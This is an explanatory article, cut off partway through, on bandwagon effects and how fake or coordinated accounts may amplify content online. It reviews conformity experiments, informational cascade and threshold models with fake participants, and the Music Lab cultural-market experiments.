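# Bandwagon effects in online information spread and the amplification of coordinated content

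## What a bandwagon effect is and where fake accounts enter

A bandwagon effect occurs when a person becomes more likely to do something because others have done it, or appear to have done it. The name comes from the wagon that carried the band in a circus parade, and in the nineteenth century Americans began using it in politics for people who join whichever side looks likely to win. In 1950 the economist Harvey Leibenstein defined it more narrowly as the extra demand for a good that arises because other people are consuming it, as Gisser, McClure and colleagues recount in *Bandwagons and Market Demand* (2009). Leibenstein thought such demand could not grow without end, because buyers have limited incomes. That limit is weak on social media, where liking a post is free and takes only a moment.

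Fake accounts can exploit the bandwagon effect because it depends on what other people appear to have done. Theatres used to pay people to clap so that the rest of the audience would think the play was well liked. On a social platform, software or hired people can create the same impression with likes, shares and views. Nobody seriously disputes that this happens, but it is unclear how much genuine human activity it sets off.

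### Why people follow a crowd

People follow others mainly because they infer quality from other people's choices or because they want to be where others are. Granovetter and Soong (1986), in *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, point out that a passer-by may read a full restaurant as a sign of good food, or may simply find an empty one depressing. They also describe a "reverse bandwagon", in which people stay away because too many others have come.

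In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard call the two motives "informational" influence, which means accepting what others say as evidence about reality, and "normative" influence, which means conforming to what others expect. Social proof, a term the psychologist Robert Cialdini introduced in the 1980s, is close to informational influence. It means treating other people's actions as evidence of what is true, good or appropriate. Economists have shown that this can lead to an informational cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own information and follow earlier choices.

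One version of Deutsch and Gerard's experiment resembles a feed with fake likes. They asked 101 students to match the lengths of lines, an easy task, after learning the answers of three other participants. In the face-to-face version, the three were accomplices who gave wrong answers aloud on most rounds. In the anonymous version, each student sat behind a partition and saw the others' answers only as lights on a panel, which an assistant controlled with hidden switches. None of those answers came from a real participant.

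Students who had not written down their own judgment beforehand made an average of 7.08 errors toward the false answers when face to face, and 5.92 behind the partition. So anonymity reduced the group's influence, but most of it remained. When the experimenters told another set of partitioned students that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47. Seven of those 15 students mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the group. These samples are small, and many students in the anonymous version did not realize that nobody could identify them, so a wish to fit in probably still explains some of the 5.92 errors. Still, signals from invented people were enough to shift judgments on a question with an obvious right answer.

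A fake account's influence depends on why readers follow the crowd. An anonymous like can pass as evidence that a post is good, but it gives readers much less reason to want to fit in unless the account poses as a member of a group they care about.

### Popularity cues

Online, people mostly see the crowd through popularity cues, which are visible signs of others' behaviour such as a count of likes, shares or views, or a place on a trending list. *Popularity cues in online media* (Haim, Kümpel and Brosius, 2018) distinguishes two ways such counts work. Users can read a count directly as a social signal. The platform can also use the count to rank posts, so popularity affects which posts users see, even if they never look at the number.

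A count means little without something to compare it with. Haim and colleagues give the example of 230 product reviews, which is a lot for a belt but not for a smartphone. They also suggest that people may see cues from other users as more independent and diverse than an editor's recommendation. Coordinated accounts exploit this assumption, since a hundred likes from accounts that one operator controls reflect at most one person's opinion.

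Researchers disagree about how much the cues change behaviour. Kümpel and Haim (2016), in *Popularity indicators in online media*, reviewed 61 papers and found that the effects were disputed and depended largely on how much guidance users needed, what they intended to do and how involved they were with the subject. Counts steered readers in some experiments on news selection but had very little effect in others.

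### One post, step by step

Someone backing a post that makes a political claim can use accounts they control or rent to like and share it in its first few minutes. This need not cost much. *Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social Media* (2023) describes a purchase of 100 Twitter likes for 3.85 US dollars in April 2022, through a website that anyone could use.

The post's displayed count rises at once, and so does its standing in the ranking system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) explains that platforms tune ranking to favour popular items because they use engagement as a stand-in for quality or authority. The details differ between platforms and change often, and these descriptions of Twitter predate much of its present design as X.

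More people now see the post. Some share it because they like what it says, and would have done so whatever the count. Others share it because they take the high count as a sign that the post is important, true, or at least safe to be seen sharing. Each new share adds to the count and puts the post in front of the sharer's own followers, which extends the sharing cascade, the tree of reshares that grows from one post. The higher count feeds back into the ranking, so the post reaches still more people, and part of that count now comes from real people.

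The loop may not sustain itself. If each extra share leads to fewer than one further share on average, the effect fades, and the coordinated accounts have produced only a temporary increase. The loop can also stop at any step; for example, the platform may discard the purchased likes, or users may see the post and scroll past.

### What the final count mixes together

When the activity dies down, the platform displays one number. At least four things have gone into it.

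Shares of a post promoted by coordinated accounts can come from four sources. The coordinated accounts share it themselves, which is direct inflation. Other people copy them, sharing the post because of its high count. Ranking gives the post extra exposure, so it reaches people who share it on its merits but would never otherwise have come across it. The remaining shares come from people who would have been interested anyway.

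An example with invented figures shows how these interact. Suppose that without coordinated shares, 10,000 people would have seen post A and 1 per cent of them would have shared it, giving it 100 shares. Coordinated accounts then add 200 shares. As a result, the ranking system shows the post to 12,000 people, and the higher count raises the sharing rate to 1.25 per cent. People outside the operation now share it 150 times, and the display reads 350. Post B is more appealing, so 1.5 per cent of the 10,000 people who see it share it. It also receives 200 coordinated shares, which have no effect on anyone, and its display reads 350 too.

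| Part of the count | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inflation | 200 | 200 |
| Interest people would have had anyway | 100 | 150 |
| Extra exposure alone | 20 | 0 |
| Copying alone | 25 | 0 |
| Exposure and copying together | 5 | 0 |
| Displayed total | 350 | 350 |

Exposure and copying together have their own row because their effects multiply. Five of the shares would not have happened without both a wider audience and a higher rate of sharing, so any rule that assigned them to one cause would be arbitrary.

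The central question about coordinated amplification is how many of a post's human shares would not have happened without the coordinated accounts. If H₁ is the number of human shares a post received and H₀ is the number it would have received without the coordinated activity, then induced sharing is H₁ − H₀. This is 50 for post A and zero for post B, although both display the same total. Even a perfect bot detector could not tell the posts apart, because removing the 200 coordinated shares from each would leave both with 150 human shares. H₀ is counterfactual, so researchers must estimate it from experiments or careful comparisons.

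Induced sharing and the bandwagon effect overlap but are different. The 20 people who shared post A only because the ranking showed it to them weren't copying anyone, but the coordinated accounts still caused their shares. Some of the 100 who would have shared it anyway may have been following earlier genuine shares, which is a bandwagon effect without manipulation. Induced sharing can also be negative, if users recognise a coordinated push and decide not to share the post, or if the platform demotes the post as a penalty.

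Even without fake accounts, bandwagon effects can make it hard for platforms to estimate what users like. *The Bandwagon Effect* (2022) concludes that when people follow each other's choices, even a large amount of feedback may not yield an accurate estimate of their preferences.

### Bots, fans and fake identities

Researchers distinguish three concepts, while public debate tends to use "bots" for anything suspicious. An automated account, or bot, uses software to produce some or all of its posts, likes or shares. Coordinated behaviour is unusually similar or synchronised activity by several accounts, whether or not they are fake. It is called coordinated inauthentic behaviour when it relies on fake accounts or misrepresented identity.

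Coordination, automation and inauthenticity don't always occur together. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, cite research that found little or no correlation between coordination and automation. Activists can coordinate openly under their own names, and a person with a single fake profile can act alone.

Fan campaigns are the clearest case of coordination by real people. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a two-year study of 43 organisers from 12 fan clubs in China, who direct large numbers of ordinary fans to like, comment on and replay videos to raise a pop idol's numbers. The organisers work out each platform's rules by trial and error and publish tutorials. A fan employed at the company behind the Chinese platform Weibo suggested concentrating engagement on the top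 post within a topic, and one organiser passed on the tip. The topic then trended for about two hours. The organiser took this as proof that the method worked, though nobody knows whether the topic would have trended anyway.

Such campaigns are large enough that platforms have changed their design in response. Weibo moved entertainment topics to a separate trending list in December 2020, and the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays in 2023. One organiser told Xiao and colleagues that Weibo may also classify human fans' mass replies as bot-like and push them to the bottom of the comments, which wastes the whole effort.

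*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a quite different network of 68 accounts. Of these, 21 had usernames made of the word "user" and 12 to 14 digits. These 21 often also had a generic picture, an empty biography and an inflated follower count. The network's accounts posted identical political content in sync and used synthetic voices. The researchers had no access to the operators and inferred central control from this pattern.

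A fan who replays a muted video forty times adds direct inflation to a count, just as a fake account does, and in both cases induced sharing depends on how people outside the campaign react. Fake accounts differ in that they deceive others about who is acting, and platform rules are based on that difference. In its *Inauthentic behaviour* policy, Meta reserves the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for sophisticated operations in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or appear authentic.

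Some coordinated campaigns are hard to classify as authentic or inauthentic. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) describes how teenagers organised on TikTok in June 2020 to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stay away, which inflated the expected attendance. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it involved no fake accounts and no attempt to mislead Facebook's users. Platforms can also disagree about the same campaign. Google and Twitter removed accounts belonging to Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign, for being part of an influence or information operation, while Reddit judged the material poor and one-sided but within its rules.

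Academic data sets usually cannot distinguish fake accounts from sincere users who behave similarly. Cinelli and colleagues, for example, labelled Twitter accounts as coordinated if their retweeting histories were among the most similar in the data, so a devoted party volunteer could be labelled as easily as a paid troll.

### Why researchers disagree

Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* that journalists and governments have claimed coordinated behavior has definite effects on political outcomes, while scientific studies have often found no measurable effects.

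The case for alarm rests mostly on the mechanism. Engagement is cheap to buy, ranking systems promote posts that have it, and people respond to high counts. *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data* (2023) points to evidence that high counts make users more likely to engage with low-credibility posts and less likely to fact-check them. Each step is plausible and has some support, but the combined effect can still be very small, and people may share a post without changing their opinions.

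Sceptics point to operations that drew little engagement. Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) describes a network that posted mainly in Arabic, Farsi and Russian and praised the US military. Most of its posts had little or no engagement from authentic communities. This is direct evidence that the operation failed, but Meta has an interest in reporting low impact, and more skilful operations may escape detection.

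Results also vary between operations. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had limited influence in sharing cascades from the 2019 UK general election, but in several state-backed campaigns they had at least as much influence as the best-connected accounts in the network. The estimates for the state-backed campaigns come from simulated spread over records of who retweeted whom, so they measure how well placed the accounts were to reach people, not how many people they swayed.

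Some of the disagreement comes from records that fit both views. In the UK election data, Cinelli and colleagues found coordinated accounts mostly in small cascades, which suggests they failed to spread content widely. But a cascade full of coordinated accounts has reached few other users, while a successful operation would produce a large cascade in which coordinated accounts were a small minority. A popular post that a few coordinated accounts happened to share would look the same in the data.

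## Mathematical models of herding with fake participants

Economists and sociologists modelled herding long before people could buy likes, and most of their models include only sincere participants. The effect of adding fake participants depends heavily on how a model assumes people interpret the crowd's behaviour. Under some assumptions one fake participant sways everyone, while under others a few fakes hurt the product they are promoting.

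### Two early choices can be enough

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee described 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone initially thinks restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be better, but 99 of them receive private information that favours B. The one person whose information favours A happens to choose first. The second person sees that choice, finds it cancels out her own information, and falls back on A's slight initial advantage. The third person therefore learns nothing new from her choice and does the same. All 100 end up at A, although between them they had overwhelming evidence for B.

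*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presented a similar model in the same year, and later work on fake participants builds on this version. People decide one at a time whether to buy an item that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, a hint about quality that is correct with probability p. Everyone can see what earlier people chose, but not their signals. Each person wants to buy the item only if it is good and doesn't care about fitting in.

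If p = 0.7, a positive signal is 7/3 times as likely for a good item as for a bad one. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, therefore multiplies the odds that the item is good by 7/3 after a positive signal and by 3/7 after a negative one. The first person starts at even odds and follows her signal. If she buys, the second person can infer that her signal was positive. If his own is positive too, the odds are 49 to 9 and he buys. If it is negative, the two signals cancel, and we assume he breaks the tie by following his own. His choice therefore reveals his signal in both cases.

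If the first two people both bought, the odds that the item is good are 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent, before the third person considers her own signal. A negative signal only lowers this to 70 per cent, so she buys anyway. She is now in an informational cascade, because she would buy whatever her signal was. Others can therefore learn nothing about her signal from her purchase, which leaves the fourth person and everyone after in the same position she was in. If the first two people had disagreed, their choices would have cancelled out, and the third person would have been in the same position as the first.

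Let x be the chance that the crowd settles on buying a bad item. The first two people both receive misleading signals with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With probability 0.42 their signals disagree and the process restarts. So x = 0.09 + 0.42x, which gives about 0.155. Someone relying on their own signal alone would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so following the crowd roughly halves the chance of error. If people could see one another's signals as well as their choices, the chance of error would shrink towards zero as the crowd grew.

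In Bikhchandani and colleagues' worked example, an undecided person flips a coin, and this tie rule raises the chance of a wrong outcome from 0.155 to 0.247. The second buyer may have bought against his own signal, so two purchases are weaker evidence, but the third person still follows them.

Once an informational cascade has begun, a count of two million buyers contains no more information than a count of two. Cascades are therefore fragile, and Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal can be enough to make people consult their own information again. They calculate that, with a signal accuracy of 0.75 and no public information, the thousandth person has an 81 per cent chance of being in the correct cascade. This rises to 86 per cent with an average of one public signal per thousand decisions, and to 98 per cent with ten. A fact-check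 might act as such a signal online, although how much real crowds correct themselves is an empirical question, which researchers have studied by running the same market several times.

How well the model fits social media depends partly on what the platform shows its users. People in the model can see rejections as well as adoptions. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people don't need the full history, because the difference between the two counts contains all the information they need. A like count, however, gives only the adoptions. Users who scroll past a post leave no public trace, so a reader has to guess the number of rejections, perhaps from the number of views.

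Choices in the model are also coarse. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) that when people can choose from a continuous range, small differences in their signals usually show up in what they do, and informational cascades don't form. Banerjee's full model is an exception because, although its range of choices is continuous, it rewards only the exactly correct one, so copying someone exactly is better than choosing something close. A written comment reveals much more of what its author thinks than a like, which is about as coarse as a choice can be.

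### Buyers who always say yes

*Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) adds fake buyers to this queue. Each arrival is fake with probability ε, and a fake always reports a purchase, whatever the item's quality. Honest buyers know ε but can't identify the fakes.

Knowing this, an honest buyer discounts every purchase. If the item is good, the next reported choice is a "buy" with probability p + (1 − p)ε, where the second term comes from fakes who replace people with negative signals. If the item is bad, the probability is (1 − p) + pε. The ratio of the two gives the strength of the evidence, and dividing its logarithm by that of one honest signal gives the weight of a "buy":

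η = log{[p + (1 − p)ε] / [(1 − p) + pε]} / log[p / (1 − p)]

Without fakes, a "buy" has a weight of 1. With a signal accuracy of 0.7 and 10 per cent fakes, a "buy" has probability 0.73 for a good item and 0.37 for a bad one, and its weight falls to 0.80. With 50 per cent fakes, the weight is 0.32. A refusal always has a weight of 1 because only honest people refuse.

Honest buyers in effect keep a running score, adding η for each purchase and subtracting 1 for each refusal. When the score is above +1, everyone buys regardless of their signal, and when it is below −1, every honest person refuses. In between, people follow their own signals.

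Poojary and Berry prove that a small enough share of fake buyers hurts the seller, even though fakes add purchases to the record. Without fakes, one purchase and one refusal cancel exactly, and it then takes two more refusals to push the score past −1 and end honest buying. If even one buyer in a thousand is fake, a purchase counts for slightly less than a refusal, so the same pair leaves the score just below zero and one more refusal is enough. It still takes two more purchases to get everyone buying, and such a small share of fakes adds hardly any purchases to make up for the lost honest ones.

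For a bad item, the chance that everyone settles on buying drops from 0.155 with no fakes to 0.138 with a vanishingly small share of them. According to the equations, the operation breaks even at about 2.3 per cent fakes, and below that share it does worse than if it had used none. Honest sellers suffer more, since the same vanishingly small share cuts the chance that everyone settles on buying a good item from 0.845 to 0.750.

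A larger drop comes when about 31.4 per cent of arrivals are fake. Just below that share, each purchase has a weight of slightly more than one half, so two in a row from an even score are enough to start everyone buying. Just above it, the weight falls below one half and three are needed. The chance of everyone buying the bad item falls from 0.365, its highest value at any share of fakes, to 0.215, roughly what the seller could have achieved with 10 per cent fakes. Similar drops occur at higher shares, each time the number of purchases needed rises by one. Even as the share of fakes approaches 100 per cent, honest buyers end up buying the bad item only about 34 per cent of the time.

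These exact jumps are unlikely to appear in real data, because they occur only when everyone has the same signal accuracy and does the arithmetic perfectly, so that the whole crowd changes its behaviour at the same point. Exact ties have large effects even without fakes. Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025), in *Observational Learning with a Budget*, find that making signals very slightly more reliable for one kind of item than for the other lowers the chance of a correct outcome from 0.84 to 0.75, at an accuracy of about 0.7. *Welfare effects of ex-ante bias and tie-breaking rules on Observational Learning*, by Poojary and Berry, also returns to the tie rule and to the assumption that buyers start with no bias. The more robust idea is that people who know about fakes discount what they see, which can hurt an operation more than its fake purchases help it.

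Han (2024), in *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents*, adds a second group of fakes who always refuse, as with one-star reviews from a competitor, so refusals lose weight too. If 10 per cent of arrivals always buy and another 10 per cent always refuse, both kinds of choice have a weight of 0.78 at signal accuracy 0.7. Han finds that adding fake refusals generally reduces the chance of everyone buying a bad item, and also makes the sudden drops smaller. The drop at 31.4 per cent moves to 28.3 per cent when a tenth of arrivals are fake refusers. Fake refusals partly protect the public from fake purchases when the item is bad, but mislead the public when it is good.

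### When people misjudge the fakes

Someone glancing at a like count is unlikely to know the exact share of fakes or which side they are on. The opposite extreme, in which buyers believe that everyone is honest, is easy to calculate. Suppose the same fakes arrive, but buyers count each purchase in full. Once honest people have stopped buying, assume they dismiss any stray purchase as a mistake. The table compares the two cases for a bad item and a signal accuracy of 0.7.

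| Share of fakes | Weight of a "buy" if buyers know the share | Chance everyone buys, if buyers know | Chance everyone buys, if buyers suspect nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.220 | 0.256 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.349 | 0.520 |
| 32% | 0.49 | 0.220 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.275 | 0.775 |

The paradox disappears when buyers don't suspect that there are fakes, and more fakes then always help the seller. With a 50 per cent share of fakes, the seller's chance of success is nearly three times as high as it is when buyers know about them.

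The gap widens when fake participants act early. In Poojary and Berry's model they arrive at random, whereas someone who buys likes in a post's first few minutes places them where they have the most influence. If nobody suspects anything, two fake purchases at the head of the queue guarantee that everyone buys, and a single one raises the chance of this from 0.155 to 0.41. Bikhchandani and colleagues described a similar effect in 1992. In their model, if the first person is known to have a slightly more accurate signal than the rest, everyone copies that person immediately. They concluded that anyone trying to change a community's behaviour should start with its early, well-informed leaders. By the same logic, one fake account that passes for an expert could have as much influence as many anonymous ones.

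Real users presumably fall somewhere between full knowledge of fake participants and complete unawareness of them. The closest published model of that middle ground is in Bohren's *Informational herding with model misspecification* (2016), though it contains no fake participants. In the model, some people see earlier choices and others rely only on their own signals, but those who see the choices may misjudge how many others do. If they greatly underestimate the amount of copying, they treat repeated choices as new evidence, and the crowd can become permanently convinced of something false. If they greatly overestimate it, they discount real evidence so heavily that opinion never settles. If their error is modest in either direction, they eventually learn the truth.

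People who take a hundred purchased likes for a hundred independent opinions are overcounting the crowd, much as they do when they mistake copied choices for independent ones. The analogy is imperfect because a copied choice indirectly reflects someone's information, while a purchased like reflects none. Bohren concludes that when people overcount the crowd, their confidence keeps growing, so corrections have to come early and often. This probably applies to purchased likes too. By contrast, in the original model, an informational cascade is as easy to break after a million choices as after three.

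It is less clear whether small errors are harmless. In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) model people who differ in tastes and observe random samples of others' actions. They find that even slight misperceptions of what other people are like can badly damage long-run learning. *Strategic Observational Learning* (2022) contrasts this with work by Bohren and Hauser, where learning survives small errors. So theory alone doesn't show that being roughly right about the number of fakes is enough for people to learn well.

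People may also know how much manipulation there is but not whom it favours. *Learning in a Post-Truth World* gives an example in which a quarter of all messages are misinformation and genuine news is right 60 per cent of the time. Everyone knows both figures but not how the misinformation is divided between the two sides, and every division is equally likely.

If 64 per cent of the misinformation supports the false side, 54 per cent of all messages support the truth. The messages would look exactly the same if the other side were right and nearly all the misinformation opposed it, so a perfectly rational reader can't tell the two situations apart and keeps their original view. This ambiguity arises whenever more than 60 per cent of the misinformation supports the false side, so a society of rational readers fails to agree on the truth 40 per cent of the time. Naive readers, who take messages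 at face value and average their opinions with everyone else's, fail only when more than 80 per cent of the misinformation supports the false side, which happens 20 per cent of the time.

Aymanns, Foerster and Georg (2017) seem to contradict this in *Fake News in Social Networks*, where they find that awareness helps. They trained small neural networks to play a game in which ten connected agents repeatedly endorse or oppose a claim. Each agent receives a private signal and sees its neighbours' past choices. An adversary then distorted some agents' private signals, as a targeted advertisement might. Agents trained without an adversary were misled more than those trained with one. But training with an adversary let agents adapt to a particular kind of attack, whereas the rational readers in the other example know only that someone is lying. A general warning about bots may therefore help less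 than information about what a particular set of bots is promoting. The targeted agents in the simulation are also more like sincere people misled by an advertiser than accounts controlled by an operator.

### Thresholds

Unlike these models of rational and naive people, threshold models don't assume that people are trying to work out what is true. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, who set out the approach in 1978, described each person by a single number, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person will join. This threshold might reflect caution, a wish to belong or a judgment about quality.

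Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. If their thresholds run 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would join. An observer would probably call the first crowd violent and the second peaceful, although they differ only by one point in one person's threshold.

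One fake participant is enough to make everyone in the second crowd riot. There now appear to be two rioters, so both people with threshold 2 join. That makes four, so the people with thresholds 3 and 4 join, and the process continues until everyone has joined. In the notation for induced sharing, H₀ is 1 and H₁ is 100, so a single fake has induced 99 people to act. In the first crowd the same fake induces nobody, because everyone would have joined anyway. If the lowest thresholds were 0, 10 and 10, it would take nine fakes to induce anyone to join.

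Once all 100 real participants have joined, exposing the fake one doesn't help, because each of them can still see 99 others, which is enough for even the most reluctant. An informational cascade is almost the opposite, since a little new information can break it however many people have joined. A platform that deletes fake accounts a week later might therefore end an informational cascade but have no effect on the first kind of herd.

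The riot is a contrived case, but sharp tipping points also appear with smoother distributions. Suppose a large population's thresholds follow a bell curve, with an average of 25 per cent of the population and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Without fakes, about 0.8 per cent of people take part. Adding fakes equal to 3 per cent of the population raises genuine participation only to about 2.7 per cent. With fakes equal to 4 per cent, participation no longer stalls at a low level, and practically everyone joins. A researcher who had studied only campaigns of the smaller size would have seen a weak effect and had little warning that a slightly larger campaign could draw in almost the whole population.

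Real thresholds are more complicated. People may drop out when a crowd gets too large, like the customers in Granovetter and Soong's reverse bandwagon, and someone may join after seeing three friends do so but need to see three hundred strangers. Most users also see only a small part of what others do, so a fake participant may push one circle of friends past their thresholds but go unnoticed in the next.

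### How many sources it takes

Contagion models add a network of who sees whom. In a simple contagion, a single contact can be enough to pass something on, as with a cold or gossip. In a complex contagion, people adopt something only after encountering it from several sources. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy drew this distinction in 2007, partly to explain why some behaviours spread poorly through networks that carry news quickly. For example, a person can hear a rumour from one acquaintance in a distant city, but may join a risky protest only after seeing several people they know do so.

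Extra sources might matter for several reasons. A surprising story seems less likely to be one person's invention when different people tell it. An action feels more acceptable once several friends have taken part. Some things, such as a messaging app, become useful only when enough of the people around you have them. Fake accounts can make a story seem more credible fairly easily, as long as they appear independent. Making an action seem acceptable is harder unless the accounts have built up some standing in the group, and they can't really make a messaging app more useful, because its value comes from the real people on it.

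An operator needs different tactics for the two kinds of contagion. Suppose ten fake accounts have 100 real followers each and, under simple contagion, each account a person sees sharing a post gives a 2 per cent chance that the person shares it too. If the ten audiences don't overlap, 1,000 people see the post from one account each, and about 20 share it. If all ten accounts have the same 100 followers, each follower has about an 18 per cent chance of sharing, which produces nearly the same total, about 18 shares.

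Under complex contagion, suppose instead that people share a post only after seeing it from at least three separate accounts, and that one in five then does so. The accounts with separate audiences now produce no shares, while those with a common audience produce 20. One account posting ten times would also produce none, because it is still a single source. Operators therefore have a reason to run many accounts and aim them at the same community. Researchers have tested the underlying prediction with bots on Twitter.

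How far the post spreads after those first human shares depends on how readily other people pass it on. In a simple contagion where each share leads on average to R further shares, and R is below 1, each initial share eventually produces an average of R/(1 − R) others. If R is 0.5, 20 human shares lead to about 20 more; if R is 0.8, they lead to about 80. This formula doesn't apply to a complex contagion, because the twentieth share may have no effect or may be the third one that somebody needed to see before sharing the post.

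A public like count shows the apparent crowd to everyone, so an operator no longer needs followers in the right places in the network. But the count doesn't show who liked the post, and it is an open question whether "312 likes" affects a reader the same way three friends do.

### Telling the models apart

These models show that a few fake participants could have a large effect even if people aren't foolish, but that this isn't inevitable. Two hundred fake likes could reduce genuine interest, do nothing, add a modest number of shares or prompt an entire population to share, depending on values that can't be derived from a model.

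One of those numbers is how heavily people weigh the crowd against their own judgment. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants guessed in sequence after receiving private signals and seeing some earlier guesses. They went against their own signals only 36.8 per cent as often as a model of naive herding predicts. They still showed signs of herding, and groups whose members could see more of the earlier guesses were more likely to do either very well or very badly. The naive model therefore predicts the right direction but greatly overestimates how readily people abandon their own information.

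The models also make different predictions that an experiment could test. If people are inferring quality from likes, telling them that half the likes are fake should quickly reduce sharing, but if they have joined because enough real people are already there, the disclosure should make little difference. An experiment could also vary the number of fake likes, since simple contagion predicts a fairly steady increase in sharing and threshold models predict long flat stretches with occasional jumps.

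Jumps like that make averages hard to interpret. Suppose an operation promotes 100 posts, and 99 gain nothing while one passes a tipping point and gains 10,000 human shares. The average gain is 100 shares per post, but a study of 20 of those posts would have an 80 per cent chance of missing the successful one and finding no effect. A journalist who started from the successful post would overestimate the operation's effect.

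Thresholds are also difficult to infer from platform records. Suppose a user scrolls past a post with three likes, then shares it later when it has 40. If they shared it because of the higher count, their threshold is between 4 and 40. But they may have shared it for reasons unrelated to the likes, such as having more time on the second visit or having heard a friend mention the subject.

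## Experiments that run the same market several times

A platform's records describe only one course of events. If a post with purchased likes becomes a hit, no one can tell from the records how many people would have shared it without those likes. The same problem arises when no one has cheated. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book, which then sold millions of copies. The sales figures could be explained by how much readers loved the book, or by some lucky early sales that led to more.

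Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine explaining a book's success by rewinding the world to its publication day and running history again several times. If the book succeeded every time, its appeal would be the likely reason, but if it succeeded only once, chance must have played a large part.

Researchers can build a small online market and randomly divide its visitors into groups, which they cannot do with the real market for a book like Harry Potter. Visitors see the choices made in their own group but not in the others, so popularity develops separately in each. Since the groups start out alike, any differences too large to be sampling noise must come from people reacting to each other's choices. Another group, whose members see nobody else's choices, shows what people pick on their own.

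### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a music market built for an experiment. Its website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it for free. Each visitor entered one of nine "worlds" and did not know that the others existed. In eight of them, visitors saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, independent world, they saw only the names of the songs and bands. All download counts started at zero.

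In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid of 16 rows and three columns, in a different random order for each visitor, so a song's popularity had no effect on its position. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds that displayed download counts.

In the first experiment, downloads of one song varied widely between worlds. *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) lists 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 downloads of "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky in the eight worlds. The independent world had about twice as many visitors and produced 44 downloads, equivalent to 22 for a group of the usual size. If people had chosen independently, a group of that size would rarely have produced fewer than about 13 downloads or more than about 32, but three of the eight worlds did.

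To compare whole markets, Salganik and colleagues measured how unequal success was within a world and how much it varied between worlds. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in market share between two randomly chosen songs, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets all the downloads. A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its market share between two worlds. If a song won 1, 2 and 6 per cent of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 1, 4 and 5 percentage points, and its unpredictability would be about 3.3 points. The market's unpredictability is the average over all 48 songs. There was only one independent world, so to measure unpredictability there, they split its visitors randomly in half 1,000 times and compared the halves.

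In both experiments, every world with counts was more unequal than the independent one, and success was less predictable. According to Salganik and Watts, the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the grid worlds and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the ranked worlds, against 0.19 in the second experiment's independent world. Unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher with the ranked list than with the grid, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06). Comparing the two experiments is also less reliable than comparing worlds within each one, because the visitors came from different parts of the recruiting website. About 36 per cent were female in the first experiment and 74 per cent in the second.

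The grid gives cleaner evidence of copying than the ranked list because position cannot explain the result. Visitors to the grid had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to whichever song was the most downloaded at the time, compared with about 7 per cent for a song of average popularity. In the second experiment, which used the ranked list, the figures were almost 50 per cent and about 5 per cent. Some of that larger gap presumably came from people starting at the top of the page, which they might have done even without download counts. That experiment therefore mixes copying with extra exposure, as a ranked feed does.

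The counts seem to have worked mainly by changing which songs people tried. In the first experiment, visitors downloaded 30.2 per cent of the songs they heard in worlds with counts and 29.3 per cent in the independent world. A high count brought a song more listeners, but they still heard it before deciding whether to download it. Many social media posts can spread without this step, since people can share a headline without opening the article.

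The songs' own appeal, which Salganik and colleagues measured by popularity in the independent world, also mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a third experiment with 2,930 older and more international visitors, inequality was similar to that in the earlier ranked worlds, but unpredictability seemed lower. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because visitors listened to about twice as many songs and so overlooked fewer good ones.

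### Turning the chart upside down

Music Lab's first three experiments used only true download counts. In a 2008 talk, *The puzzling nature of success in cultural markets*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts gave the example of the journalist David Vise, who bought 17,000 copies of his own book and later returned them. The book sold more than 180,000 copies. Whatever his reasons, nobody can tell how many later buyers his purchase attracted.

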